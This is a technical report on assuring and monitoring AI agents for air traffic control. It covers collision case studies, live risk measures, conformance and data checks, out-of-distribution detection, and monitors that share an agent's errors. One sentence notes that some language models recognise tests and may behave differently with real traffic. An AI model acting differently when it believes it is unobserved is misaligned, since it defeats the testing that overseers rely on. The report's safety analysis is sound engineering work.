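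A controller can take seconds or minutes to notice the conflict. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. (Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates American air accidents.) The pilot's response time also varies, and *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* reports that it is hard to predict.

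The slow climb from the earlier example shows how these times add up. Aircraft A climbs at 700 ft per minute through aircraft B's level, and the two lose separation 5 minutes and 8 seconds after A's clearance. Suppose the controller notices the conflict and tells A to go back down at 1,500 ft per minute.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | 14 to 204 seconds | Average times in the tower study |
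| Starting to speak | 6 seconds | A controller's response to an alert before the 2025 Washington collision |
| Radio call | 5 seconds | Assumption |
| Pilot's response | 30 seconds | Assumption, since designers of separation tools often allow several tens of seconds |
| Descending to 1,000 ft below B | 44 seconds | Calculated for the latest descent that still works |
| **Total** | **99 to 289 seconds** | |

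The conflict has to be visible by about three and a half minutes into the climb with the quickest detection, and within the first 20 seconds with the slowest. This range is only a rough guide, because the controllers in the study were watching an airport, not a radar picture of upper airspace.

An agent could detect the conflict at the next radar update and choose a clearance almost at once, which would save a lot of time if the alternative was a distracted person. Faster software would not shorten the remaining 79 seconds, which depend on the radio, the pilot and the aircraft.

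Controllers and pilots can also use up the time left to avoid a collision by talking. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a 2015 collision in South Carolina between an F-16 fighter and a small Cessna. A conflict alert appeared on the controller's display, and the controller warned the F-16 pilot three seconds later, but then told the pilot to turn only if the Cessna was not in sight. The pilot asked how far away it was, the controller repeated the condition, and the aircraft collided about 40 seconds after the first warning.

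### Failures missing from the tests

Even a score that updated every second would be of little use against a failure its designers left out. Designers can leave out a failure in at least six ways.

The traffic or weather may be unlike anything in the test set. A storm can close part of a sector and send aircraft along routes that no test contained. A learned agent will still issue clearances then, and nothing in a clearance shows that it is a poor extrapolation. Test scenarios can also contain mistakes that the developers don't notice. Karp and Iannotta report that controllers who watched Bluebird's simulations sometimes told the developers that aircraft would not have entered from a certain direction, or that a sector was the wrong shape. The developers could correct those mistakes, but controllers can only comment on the situations they see.

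Surveillance data may be missing or wrong. Pepper and colleagues describe how the London data combine several kinds of radar with position broadcasts from the aircraft, so an aircraft can still be tracked if one source is lost. Height is more vulnerable, because air traffic control normally relies on the height the aircraft reports. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found that the helicopter's altimeter had probably read about 100 ft too low, although each individual error was within the permitted tolerance. If an aircraft's reported height is wrong by that much, a scorer may record 1,000 ft of separation when the true figure is 900 ft.

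A pilot may mishear a clearance or never receive it. If two people transmit on the same frequency at once, one or both messages can be lost, and the NTSB notes that no system in use alerts the controller when this happens. If a clearance is blocked, the aircraft continues as before, so the agent needs a rule for how long to wait before repeating it.

An agent may answer too slowly when it is handling many aircraft. An agent that compares every pair of aircraft has 105 pairs to check with 15 aircraft and 435 with 30. If the checks take 2 seconds for 15 aircraft, they take more than 8 seconds for 30. Radar updates arrive about every 6 seconds, so the agent falls further behind with each one. A simulator hides this delay if it pauses until the agent has answered, because the simulated aircraft don't move in the meantime and the clearance appears in the log as immediate.

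Software or airspace may change after the tests. The FAA removed part of a helicopter route from its charts about six weeks after the Washington collision. An agent tested on the January charts would have accounted for helicopters on a route that no longer existed. The British twin can load the airspace for a given date, so the tests can be repeated, but someone has to repeat them after every change that matters.

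People adapt to automation, usually over months, so a trial that lasts an afternoon ends before their habits can change. A supervisor who has accepted 500 good clearances in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. Similarly, the NTSB warns that the many nuisance alerts controllers receive may dull their responses to critical ones. It cites an analysis of 607 conflict alerts at American control facilities and an estimate that 81% to 87% of alerts are nuisances.

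Some language models also show signs of recognising tests, so an agent built on one might behave differently with real traffic.

Most of these failures leave some trace in the records of live operation:

| Cause | Possible trace |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar traffic or weather | Aircraft depart from the agent's predictions, and it issues more corrections |
| Wrong surveillance data | Sources disagree, or a track jumps or disappears |
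| Blocked or misheard call | The readback is missing or wrong, or the aircraft keeps to its old clearance |
| Slow agent | The delay between a radar update and the resulting clearance grows with traffic |
| Changed software or airspace | A measure shifts suddenly on the date of the change |
| People adapting | Supervisors accept clearances faster and intervene less often |

A failure leaves a trace only if the log keeps the right data. If the log stores only the combined radar track, the scorer cannot detect disagreement between its sources. To find a slow agent, the scorer needs the real time of each event as well as the simulated time. An altimeter error may leave no trace, because every record repeats the same wrong height.

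### The flight plan that stopped a working system

On 28 August 2023, one unusual flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for British en route airspace. No AI agent was involved. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains the failure step by step.

The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with the international rules. EUROCONTROL's central system converted it to a European format and added extra waypoints, as usual. NATS' software then had to work out where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained that point.

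The software rejected two possible exit points because EUROCONTROL had added them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it.

That was impossible, so the software disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with identical software and disconnected as well. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds of the plan arriving.

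The software had previously processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination. Its score for the share of plans handled correctly would have been above 99.99999%, even counting the failure. By the rule of three, 15 million plans without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 5 million.

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide are thought to share a code with another. NATS' design document required the software to handle duplicates, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code, and acceptance testing did not reveal the omission. A test written for that requirement would probably have found the fault, which had not shown up in 15 million ordinary plans. This is a good reason to test an agent on known hazards individually as well as in large numbers of typical runs.

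A live score would not have helped much, because the shutdown was obvious at once and the difficulty was finding its cause. Whenever engineers reconnected the software, the message system sent it the same plan and the software stopped again. They called in NATS' most specialised engineer after more than three hours, and asked the manufacturer for help after more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

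Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 an hour for the software at busy times, so NATS had to restrict traffic. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result of the failure, and in that respect the design worked, but the failure seriously disrupted travel and affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

The incident shows that two copies of the same program are a poor defence against a fault in that program, and the same would be true of two copies of an AI agent. It doesn't show whether an agent would be more or less reliable than this software. A stoppage would also be more urgent with an agent. In 2023, controllers still had stored flight data for up to four hours ahead, but if an agent stopped, some aircraft in its sector could need a clearance within minutes.

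### Close encounters that led to no action

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The collision followed years of recorded warnings. People were controlling the traffic, and again no AI agent was involved.

The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum height there was 200 ft. According to the NTSB, a helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would have been about 75 ft below an airliner on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew further out over the river.

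Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these encounters, they were within 1,500 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically.

These encounters led to so little action partly because many of them broke no rule. Controllers often let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from an airliner they could see, and this "visual separation" has no minimum distance. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025 as potentially risky. The staff who reviewed them focused on whether the rules had been followed and classified none as a near mid-air collision.

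Other useful measures had not been calculated from the available raw data. For example, the FAA had not used radar records to track how often helicopters flew above the route's maximum height. An analysis of those records after the accident found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights (49%) on the relevant part of the route had done so at least once.

One measure of safety could not detect danger where the two routes crossed. It counted how often cockpit collision avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend. The rate near Washington had been 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, which made the airport look fairly safe. But on airliners these systems give no such instructions below about 900 ft, and the collision happened at 278 ft.

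Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted and that no standard definition existed. The NTSB found evidence that tower staff had identified a hotspot where the collision later happened and proposed changes to the charts, but met resistance within the FAA.

On the night itself, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The last two minutes went as follows:

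| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew that the airliner is circling to runway 33. They hear the runway number, but poor reception loses the word "circling" |
| 26 seconds | A conflict alert sounds in the tower |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the airliner |
| 19 seconds | The airliner's own system warns its pilots of nearby traffic but does not tell them to climb or descend |
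| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind, but someone on board presses a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocks the words. The crew then say that they can see the airliner |
| 1 second | The airline pilots react to the helicopter |

The helicopter crew had probably been looking at a different airliner. The controller's instruction might have prevented the collision if it had got through, but the controller hardly had time to notice that it hadn't and repeat it. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that a system using position broadcasts could have given the airline crew more time, with a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

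This case suggests that scores computed afterwards do not always come too late. A monthly count of close encounters would have been available years before the accident. To be useful, the count would have had to include dangerous encounters in which nobody broke a rule, and to reach people who were able and willing to move the route.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Pilots in some of the 15,214 encounters were keeping their distance by sight, and a count of encounters does not give the probability of a collision. The encounters also involved helicopters and airliners close to a runway, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent in upper airspace would fail.

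### Why conventional software needs no live score

Aviation authorities approve software before use, and it then runs for years without a live score. Some of this software, such as cockpit collision avoidance, tells pilots what to do. It is reasonable to ask why an agent should need more than approval before use.

The comparison is a serious objection to requiring a live score for every agent. But conventional approval relies on fixed behaviour, specified inputs, independent safety nets and occurrence reporting, and a learned agent fits some of these better than others.

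Fixed behaviour is the easiest to arrange, because developers can stop training the agent before its tests, lock that version and control any random choices it makes. This does not work for an agent that keeps learning in service, or one that depends on an outside language model that its supplier keeps updating.

Even a locked agent is harder to check than conventional software. After the 2023 failure, engineers could identify the missing logic for duplicate waypoints. A neural network has no separate line of code for each requirement. If it handles one kind of conflict badly, developers may have to retrain it, which can change its behaviour in conflicts it used to handle well.

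Specifying the inputs is a bigger problem. Engineers can define the format of a flight plan and test each field, but the 2023 failure shows that a combination of valid entries can still get past those tests. An agent handling fifteen aircraft receives the position, height, speed and route of each, along with the wind. Its designers can set limits, such as a maximum number of aircraft or wind speed, and have a controller take over when traffic or weather exceeds them. These limits do not rule out an unfamiliar combination of individually normal values.

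Pepper and colleagues write that regulators have begun to publish general principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but that there are no detailed published standards.

Safety nets carry over better, since conflict alert and cockpit collision avoidance work the same way whether a controller or the agent chose the clearance. But they have to be independent of the agent, because if the agent and the conflict alert rely on the same wrong height, both can miss the same conflict. The CAA panel reports that NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but did not do so for flight plans because of the cost.

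Safety nets can also interfere with each other. After a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided in 2002, FlightGlobal reported that European air traffic managers worried that reactions to the controller's alert and the cockpit system could make both less effective. A EUROCONTROL manager said many of the problems arose because engineers had developed the two separately. An agent that answered every ground alert with a new clearance could worsen this by contradicting the cockpit system.

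An agent makes occurrence reporting partly easier, because software can record every event without relying on anyone to file a report. Near Washington, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between airliners and helicopters, while radar data showed about 390 close encounters a month, though many of those needed no report. Recording also helps keep collision avoidance safe. Nobody scores it live, but the NTSB says nearly all flights record its instructions to climb or descend, so analysts can study them later. An agent's log lacks a controller's remarks that a clearance was legal but felt wrong, so supervisors would need a way to add them.

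The objection also leaves out the controller, who acts as a live check on most approved air traffic software. The software provides information, and the controller can ignore it when it looks wrong. An agent that issues its own clearances either removes this check or changes the controller's job to supervision. Collision avoidance systems do act without a controller, but only as a last resort and with a small set of possible instructions.

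Approval in advance could therefore provide much of the assurance needed for a rules-based agent like Hawk, particularly if it only made suggestions within strict limits. Engineers can read its rules and write tests for each one. If a reinforcement learning agent had authority to issue clearances, much more of its behaviour would be discovered only in service, so it would need live measurement more.

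## Measures that can be computed while aircraft are being controlled

Most metrics in an offline score cannot be computed on live traffic without changes. Some need the outcome of a clearance or the rest of the run, which has not happened yet. Others need a human assessor, more computing time than the traffic allows, or information that only a simulator has, such as the true wind. A few need data that aircraft do not send to the ground.

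| Offline metric | What it needs | Live substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation, closest point of approach | The outcome | Predicted closest approach, probability of losing separation |
| Exit-level compliance | The outcome | Probability of reaching the agreed level before the boundary |
| 3Di | The whole flight | A provisional score for the part flown so far |
| Average score on a test set | Whole runs | Distance between current traffic and the tested scenarios |
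| Clearances judged against the true wind and the pilot's delay | The simulator's hidden state | Wind worked out from aircraft reports, and a check that aircraft follow their clearances |
| Instructors' grades | A human assessor | The share of clearances a supervisor rejects, or a model that predicts grades |
| Ensured separation, from thousands of forward simulations | Too much computing time | Fewer simulations, or the test of cleared levels |
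| Fuel burn | Weight and fuel flow, for which there is no feed | An estimate from a performance model, or time spent in the sector |

Some metrics can be computed live without change. Keane and colleagues list the time that aircraft spend outside the sector before they are due to leave it, and software can total this time as it accumulates. Software can also measure the current distance between two aircraft, but once that distance falls below the minimum, it is too late for a warning.

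Instructors' grades are the hardest measure to replace. Keane and colleagues suggest weighting each metric partly by how well it correlates with those grades, and the resulting formula could run live. Counting the clearances a supervisor rejects is simpler, but the count also falls when the supervisor stops checking carefully.

A simulator supplies current data and can wait for the agent to answer. In live use, data may be out of date and aircraft keep moving while the agent responds, so the system also has to measure the age of its data and the agent's response time.

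### Predicted closest approach

The formula used earlier to find the closest point of approach in a log also works on live radar data, if both aircraft keep their present course and speed. It gives the time t* and distance d of the closest approach. If d is less than the required 5 miles, and |v| is the aircraft's relative speed, lateral separation ends at

t_in = t* − √(25 − d²)/|v|

For aircraft A and B in the earlier example, this gives a closest approach of 4.24 miles and a warning 5.14 minutes before lateral separation ends.

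The prediction is sensitive to small errors at that range. If B flies 10 knots slower than predicted, the aircraft pass 4.9 miles apart. If it flies 20 knots slower, they pass 5.5 miles apart, and no clearance was needed. One minute before the closest approach, the same 20-knot error changes the distance by only a quarter of a mile. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) finds the same pattern, with the probability of detecting a conflict rising as the aircraft converge. It also finds that the probability is higher for severe conflicts than for those in which the aircraft barely breach the minimum.

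Straight-line prediction also goes wrong when an aircraft is about to turn or level off. If A is climbing to 29,000 ft, extending its climb in a straight line takes it through B's level and produces a false warning. Software that accounts for clearances avoids this and can look further ahead. Ingenia's *Creating Smarter Skies* describes iFACTS, the NATS system that shows controllers predicted positions, heights and headings for the next 18 minutes. An airliner at 480 knots covers 144 nautical miles in that time.

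### The probability of losing separation

Predicted distances of 4.9 and 5.1 miles carry nearly the same risk, but they fall on opposite sides of the minimum. Estimating the probability of a conflict avoids this problem. *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1996) describes a method developed at NASA that treats the errors in each aircraft's predicted position as normally distributed. The method combines both aircraft's errors into a single error in their relative position, then changes coordinates to get an exact formula for the probability.

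For two straight paths, the chance of passing within 5 miles comes down to

P = Φ((5 − d)/σ) − Φ((−5 − d)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the passing distance. If the two aircraft's errors are independent, their variances add, so a standard deviation of 1 mile for each gives σ = 1.41 miles. Aircraft A and B, which are predicted to pass 4.24 miles apart, then have a 70% chance of passing within 5 miles of each other. Two aircraft predicted to pass 6 miles apart have a 24% chance.

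The same approach works for height. Suppose aircraft of A's type climb at 1,200 ft per minute on average, with a standard deviation of 300, and that the lateral paths are exactly as predicted. A needs 778 ft per minute to be 1,000 ft above B in time, so

P(loss) ≈ Φ((778 − 1,200)/300) = Φ(−1.41) ≈ 0.08

The agent can calculate this 8% risk before it issues the clearance, more than five minutes before any loss of separation. A few very slow climbs would leave A safely below B, but they hardly change the result. If the pilot takes half a minute to respond, A has to climb at 862 ft per minute and the risk rises to about 13%.

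Clearing A to 29,000 ft first removes this risk, but it lowers A's chance of reaching 34,000 ft by the sector boundary, 70 miles along its path, from 91% with the direct climb to about 10%. An agent needs both probabilities to choose well.

The 8% depends heavily on the assumed spread of climb rates. With a standard deviation of 200 the same formula gives under 2%, and with 400 it gives about 15%.

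#### Updating the probability from radar

Once A starts to climb, radar shows its actual climb rate. Suppose it has averaged 850 ft per minute for two minutes and has reached 28,700 ft. It now needs to average 732 ft per minute for the rest of the climb. If the new estimate of its rate is 850 ft per minute with a standard deviation of 100, the risk is 12%, with three minutes left to act. If A had averaged 1,300 ft per minute instead, the risk would be practically zero.

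*Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) describes a way to update predictions of an aircraft's climb during the flight. For each aircraft type, the method starts with up to 400 simple climb models, each fitted to a past flight. At every radar update, each model predicts the aircraft's height and airspeed, and the models that came closest get more weight. The weighted set then predicts the rest of the climb. The researchers tested the method on six days of British traffic from September 2019 that they had kept out of the training data.

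| Method | Average error, time to top of climb | Average error, time to bottom of descent |
|---|---|---|
| BADA, one prediction at the start | 95.6 s | 112.2 s |
| BADA, restarted from each observed height | 12.7 s | 9.9 s |
| Current smoothed speed and rate carried forward | 9.7 s | 18.6 s |
| Weighted set of models | 5.2 s | 6.6 s |

The drop from 95.6 to 5.2 seconds exaggerates the improvement. The updating methods make a new prediction at every radar update, so their averages include easy predictions made just before the aircraft levels off. The last three rows give a fairer comparison, in which the new method still roughly halves the error in climb. It did less well on some aircraft types with few past flights, such as the Boeing 787-10, for which it had only 61 training climbs.

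The method is also fast enough to run live. One climb prediction takes 0.77 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.07 for BADA. Making 400 predictions for each of 15 climbing aircraft, one after another, would take about 4.6 seconds, which fits between two radar updates. With BADA it would take 24 seconds.

But Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti tested the average prediction and left the spread for later work. The probability of losing separation depends on the spread, so the spread needs to be tested before anyone relies on the method for a figure like 8%.

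#### Whole sectors and upper bounds

Summing the probability of losing separation over every pair of aircraft gives the expected number of losses in the sector. If each of the 105 pairs among 15 aircraft has a 0.1% chance of losing separation in the next 15 minutes, the expected number is about 0.1. The sum is valid even if the pairs are not independent, and the chance of at least one loss is never higher than the expected number.

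Sometimes an upper bound is more useful than an estimate. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which describes a method for coordinating several aircraft, adds an allowance e to the required distance. If the predicted distance is always more than 5 miles plus e, the aircraft can lose lateral separation only when the error in their relative position exceeds e. Therefore

P(loss) ≤ P(error > e)

With an allowance of 2 miles, the software keeps predicted paths at least 7 miles apart. If errors of more than 2 miles occur once in 1,000 predictions, the risk is at most 0.1%. The method uses more airspace, and it requires knowing how often large errors occur, but not the exact shape of the error distribution.

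### What happens if no further clearance is given

The live check for ensured separation predicts what would happen if the agent gave no more clearances. This matters because a low probability of losing separation can depend on the agent's plan to intervene later. Keane and colleagues call the digital twin's version of the check "technical safety", which extends ordinary conflict prediction with wide margins for uncertainty.

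The forward simulations used to check a finished log can also run live. If 100 simulated copies of the sector run without a loss of separation, the risk of one could still be 3%, by the rule of three. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 copies without a loss.

Computing time becomes a problem here. The twin usually simulates one sector at 50 times real time, so simulating 15 minutes takes 18 seconds, or three radar updates. Running 100 copies in sequence takes half an hour. Running them in parallel on 100 machines takes 18 seconds, but the aircraft have moved 2.4 miles by then. A live system must therefore use a faster model of aircraft performance or simulate only the aircraft that a new clearance could affect.

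The test of cleared levels is almost instant. It would reject many safe climbs, but it could identify the clearances that need a full simulation.

### Mallard

Kent and colleagues designed Mallard to carry out this kind of check before every clearance. Its planned cycle repeats every few seconds:

1. Mallard receives the current traffic, including aircraft due within 15 minutes, and draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft as if there were no others.
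2. It simulates the next hour under normal conditions, with different winds and with late pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes of lost communication, in which aircraft continue on their last clearance.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it classifies the earliest conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement, the angle between their paths and their relative speed.
4. It tries the strategies for that kind of conflict in a fixed order. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, it first moves both to parallel lanes. Descending one aircraft comes next, then climbing one.
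5. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict can create another.
6. Once a plan passes every simulation, Mallard issues each clearance when the right conditions arise.

Mallard ties its clearances to conditions instead of clock times. In the example, it could clear A to 29,000 ft, then clear A to climb further once A and B have passed each other and are more than 5 miles apart. If B is slower than forecast, the second clearance comes later.

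The number of simulated variations affects how likely the test is to catch a problem. The direct climb to 34,000 ft passes under normal conditions, and it also passes the lost-communication test if A climbs at its usual rate. It fails only when the simulation draws a slow climb. If 8% of draws are slow enough, a test with ten draws would miss the problem more than 40% of the time, and one with fifty would miss it less than 2% of the time.

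Simulating more variations takes more computing. Mallard can change the plan up to three times in a row before it goes back and tries something else. With five strategies for each conflict, the worst case is 156 simulations of the sector, each run under several conditions. At 50 times real time, simulating one hour takes 72 seconds. Kent and colleagues expect most conflicts to need far fewer attempts, and they suggest running several attempts at once on different processor cores. Completing a cycle in a few seconds also requires a much faster simulation.

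The lanes simplify the problem. They lie 3.5 miles either side of the centre of a route, so opposite lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft in opposite lanes are therefore always at least 5 miles apart if each stays within 1 mile of its lane. If a storm forced aircraft off the lanes, Kent and colleagues would hand control back to people or to another tool.

So far, the evidence for Mallard comes from simple cases. Kent and colleagues have built the plan structure, the connection to the digital twin, the conflict classification and the main strategies. Controllers who reviewed example scenarios with them found the logic broadly familiar and suggested changes to the order of strategies. In early tests on a few scenarios with isolated conflicts, Mallard found and resolved the conflicts without creating new ones in the twin. The researchers have not yet measured its safety and computing time across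 the full set of training exercises, including those with several conflicts at once. They have also built displays of its plans but have not tested how well controllers can use them.

### Whether aircraft follow their clearances

Every prediction described so far assumes that pilots carry out the instructions they receive. Live software can check this by comparing each aircraft's actual level, heading and speed with its clearance, and by timing how long it takes to respond. CANSO (2020) reports that the electronic display system NATS introduced for controllers in Britain includes conformance monitoring of this kind. Mallard's plans also give each instruction a completion condition, so that the software can detect when the expected result has not occurred.

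For a climb, the software can divide the difference between observed and predicted height by the expected spread:

z = (observed height − predicted height)/σ

After two minutes, the average aircraft of A's type would be at 29,400 ft, with a standard deviation of 600 ft. A is at 28,700 ft, which gives it a z-score of −1.2. That is quite normal, but its risk of losing separation has risen to 12%. A live system should therefore keep conformance and risk separate, because an aircraft can follow its clearance and still be in danger.

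Conformance monitoring usually detects a problem only after the aircraft has departed from its clearance. For about the first half minute, it cannot distinguish a blocked call from a pilot who is slow to respond. Some aircraft transmit the level the crew has selected, which allows an earlier warning. Suppose the controller clears aircraft A to 29,000 ft but the crew selects 34,000 ft. At 1,200 ft per minute, A takes 100 seconds to climb the remaining 2,000 ft to 29,000 ft, so software that reads the selected level can warn up to 100 seconds before A climbs past its cleared level.

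Aircraft speeds can also be used to estimate the wind, which is known exactly in a simulator but not in live use. An aircraft's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the wind. If an aircraft flying directly downwind has a ground speed of 480 knots and a true airspeed of 420 knots, the tailwind is 60 knots. If the forecast was 40 knots, the software can correct it for the next aircraft on that route, which may be several minutes away. Keane and colleagues use a similar comparison to check the wind data in their twin, although errors in converting between types of airspeed also affect the result.

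### Data age and response time

The age of a radar position is the current time minus its time stamp. Multiplying the age by the aircraft's speed gives the distance flown since that position was recorded. At 480 knots, an airliner flies 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds. Software can estimate the missing positions only if the aircraft has not turned or changed speed. Age is among the quickest measures to act on because a missing update is obvious within seconds.

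Keane and colleagues say a live trial needs continuous monitoring of data age, with a warning when the age exceeds a set limit. They also recommend comparing the live feed with the historical record for the same period, which can only be done afterwards. Wind forecasts need their own age limit, because some of the forecasts the twin would use come at three-hour intervals.

Fresh data can still be wrong, and cleaning it can introduce new errors. If two aircraft mistakenly share a callsign, the software may treat them as one aircraft jumping back and forth at an impossible speed. A filter that removes impossible speeds could then remove a real aircraft. A health check should therefore count the data the system discards as well as the data it receives.

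The agent's response time is the time between a radar update and the resulting clearance. Keane and colleagues say that the connection between agent and twin should ideally stay within one radar update. They also call for checks on altered, lost and duplicated messages. A duplicate can be dangerous, because sending "turn left by 20 degrees" twice could turn the aircraft by 40 degrees.

Response time can give a much earlier warning if the software relates it to the number of aircraft. The agent in the earlier example, which needs 2 seconds to compare every pair among 15 aircraft, would take 5.7 seconds with 25 aircraft and 6.2 seconds with 26. The software could use the sector's expected arrivals to predict a quarter of an hour ahead that the agent would fall behind.

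### Distance from the conditions tested

An agent can have fresh data and answer promptly but still face a situation that its designers never tested. Detecting such situations is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that it should find both single unusual inputs and gradual shifts in the data as a whole. For example, a new route structure might change traffic a little every week.

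Separate limits on each input miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, can detect these:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current situation as a list of numbers, μ is the average of the tested situations, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together.

Suppose the tests contained more aircraft when more routes were in use, with a correlation of 0.8. A busy period with the numbers of aircraft and routes both two standard deviations above average gives D = 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. Suppose a storm then forces the same number of aircraft onto a few routes, so that the number of routes is two standard deviations below average. D rises to 6.3, even though both numbers are still two standard deviations from their averages.

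Real tests form several clusters, such as quiet nights and busy mornings, which a single average would fit badly. Keane and colleagues suggest drawing a boundary around each cluster and treating anything inside a boundary as familiar, since checking millions of past examples directly could take too much memory. They would have the twin warn the agent when its predictions were no longer reliable, which might in future allow the agent to give up control.

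The calculation can use expected as well as current traffic, so it can give about 15 minutes' warning for arriving aircraft and possibly hours for forecast weather.

A large distance does not mean that aircraft are in danger. Two aircraft in an otherwise empty sector might be outside the tested range but very easy to control. A small distance does not guarantee safety either, because D depends only on the numbers in its list. If the list does not include pilot errors, a misheard clearance leaves D unchanged.

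For agents that use neural networks, software can also check the network's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that sets three targets for monitoring a system in use: its input, its output and this internal representation. Methods already exist for the first two, and the paper proposes one for the third. It rejects an answer if the network has not detected the features that its answers normally depend on. The network can give a confident answer to an ordinary-looking image without detecting those features. The paper applies this check to a landing system that uses images, so the check would need separate testing on an agent that handles air traffic.

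### Two tools for reviewing recent traffic

NATS has moved one offline metric, the 3Di score, close to live use. *NATS Unveils Real-Time Flight Efficiency Tool* (Van Wagenen, 2014) describes FLOSYS, which calculates 3Di scores from radar data updated every three minutes. NATS says that most flights score between 15 and 35, where zero is perfectly efficient, and that controllers can compare a flight with others on the same route over the previous 12 months. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2016) adds that NATS can divide its scores by sector and review progress across shifts.

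Three minutes is fast enough for reviewing efficiency but far too slow for separation, since two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each get 48 nautical miles closer in that time. A score for an unfinished flight can also be misleading. Holding A at 29,000 ft immediately starts to raise its 3Di score, but the score cannot include the conflict that the level flight prevented.

At airports without control towers, pilots announce their positions to each other by radio. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of this traffic and had them identify dangers. The models analyzed the records after the flights, so this is not yet live monitoring.

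The full method was tried on one real recording from Half Moon Bay Airport in California, using radio calls, aircraft tracks, weather and a chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a pilot who had turned towards the runway in front of an aircraft with right of way. A larger test used 94 invented scenarios, 63 of them dangerous, and gave six models only the weather and a transcript of the radio calls.

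| Model, at its best setting | Dangerous scenarios missed | False alarms in normal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 0% |

These figures are promising but somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried six settings for each model and picked the best using the same 94 scenarios. With only 31 normal scenarios, a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 9%.

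The larger problem for live use is that the models received complete transcripts. One published example lasts about a minute and ends with one pilot announcing a "traffic conflict on final" and the other reporting a "near midair", when it is too late for a warning. A better test would reveal the calls one at a time and measure how long before the conflict each model gave a warning. Darrell and colleagues also say their system may be too slow and use too much power to run continuously on board an aircraft.

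### When the agent and the monitor share an error

A monitor is most useful when it doesn't share the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent issues an unsafe clearance once in 100 decisions, and a monitor with independent errors misses 5% of those. Then one unsafe clearance in every 2,000 decisions gets past the monitor. If the monitor makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent, it catches none of them and the rate stays at one in 100.

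This could easily happen with the British twin, because its trajectory predictor is available to agents as well as for scoring. Suppose the agent and the monitor both assume an average climb of 1,200 ft per minute, but on a hot day heavy aircraft average only 1,000. Both calculate an 8% risk for A's direct climb, but the same formula gives about 23% with the correct average, so their agreement provides no extra evidence. Mallard has the same weakness, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the twin would carry over into Mallard's decisions.

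Using a different predictor for the monitor helps, but it may be less independent of the twin's predictor than it looks. The twin's learned predictor is a corrected version of BADA, so a monitor that used BADA would share some of its assumptions. The climb models by Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti are separate from BADA when fitted to radar data, but those data come from September 2019, which is also part of the twin's training period. Both would miss any change in how aircraft fly since then. Even two entirely different predictors will make the same mistake if they receive the same wrong height or wind.

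Comparing predictions with what aircraft then do can reveal a shared error. If the predictor's 95% ranges are right, about 5% of climbs should fall outside them. If 10 of the last 50 climbs fell outside, when two or three were expected, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow or in the wrong place. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti plan to use such counts to improve their method. But the evidence builds up over many flights, so it can't protect the first few aircraft on a hot day.

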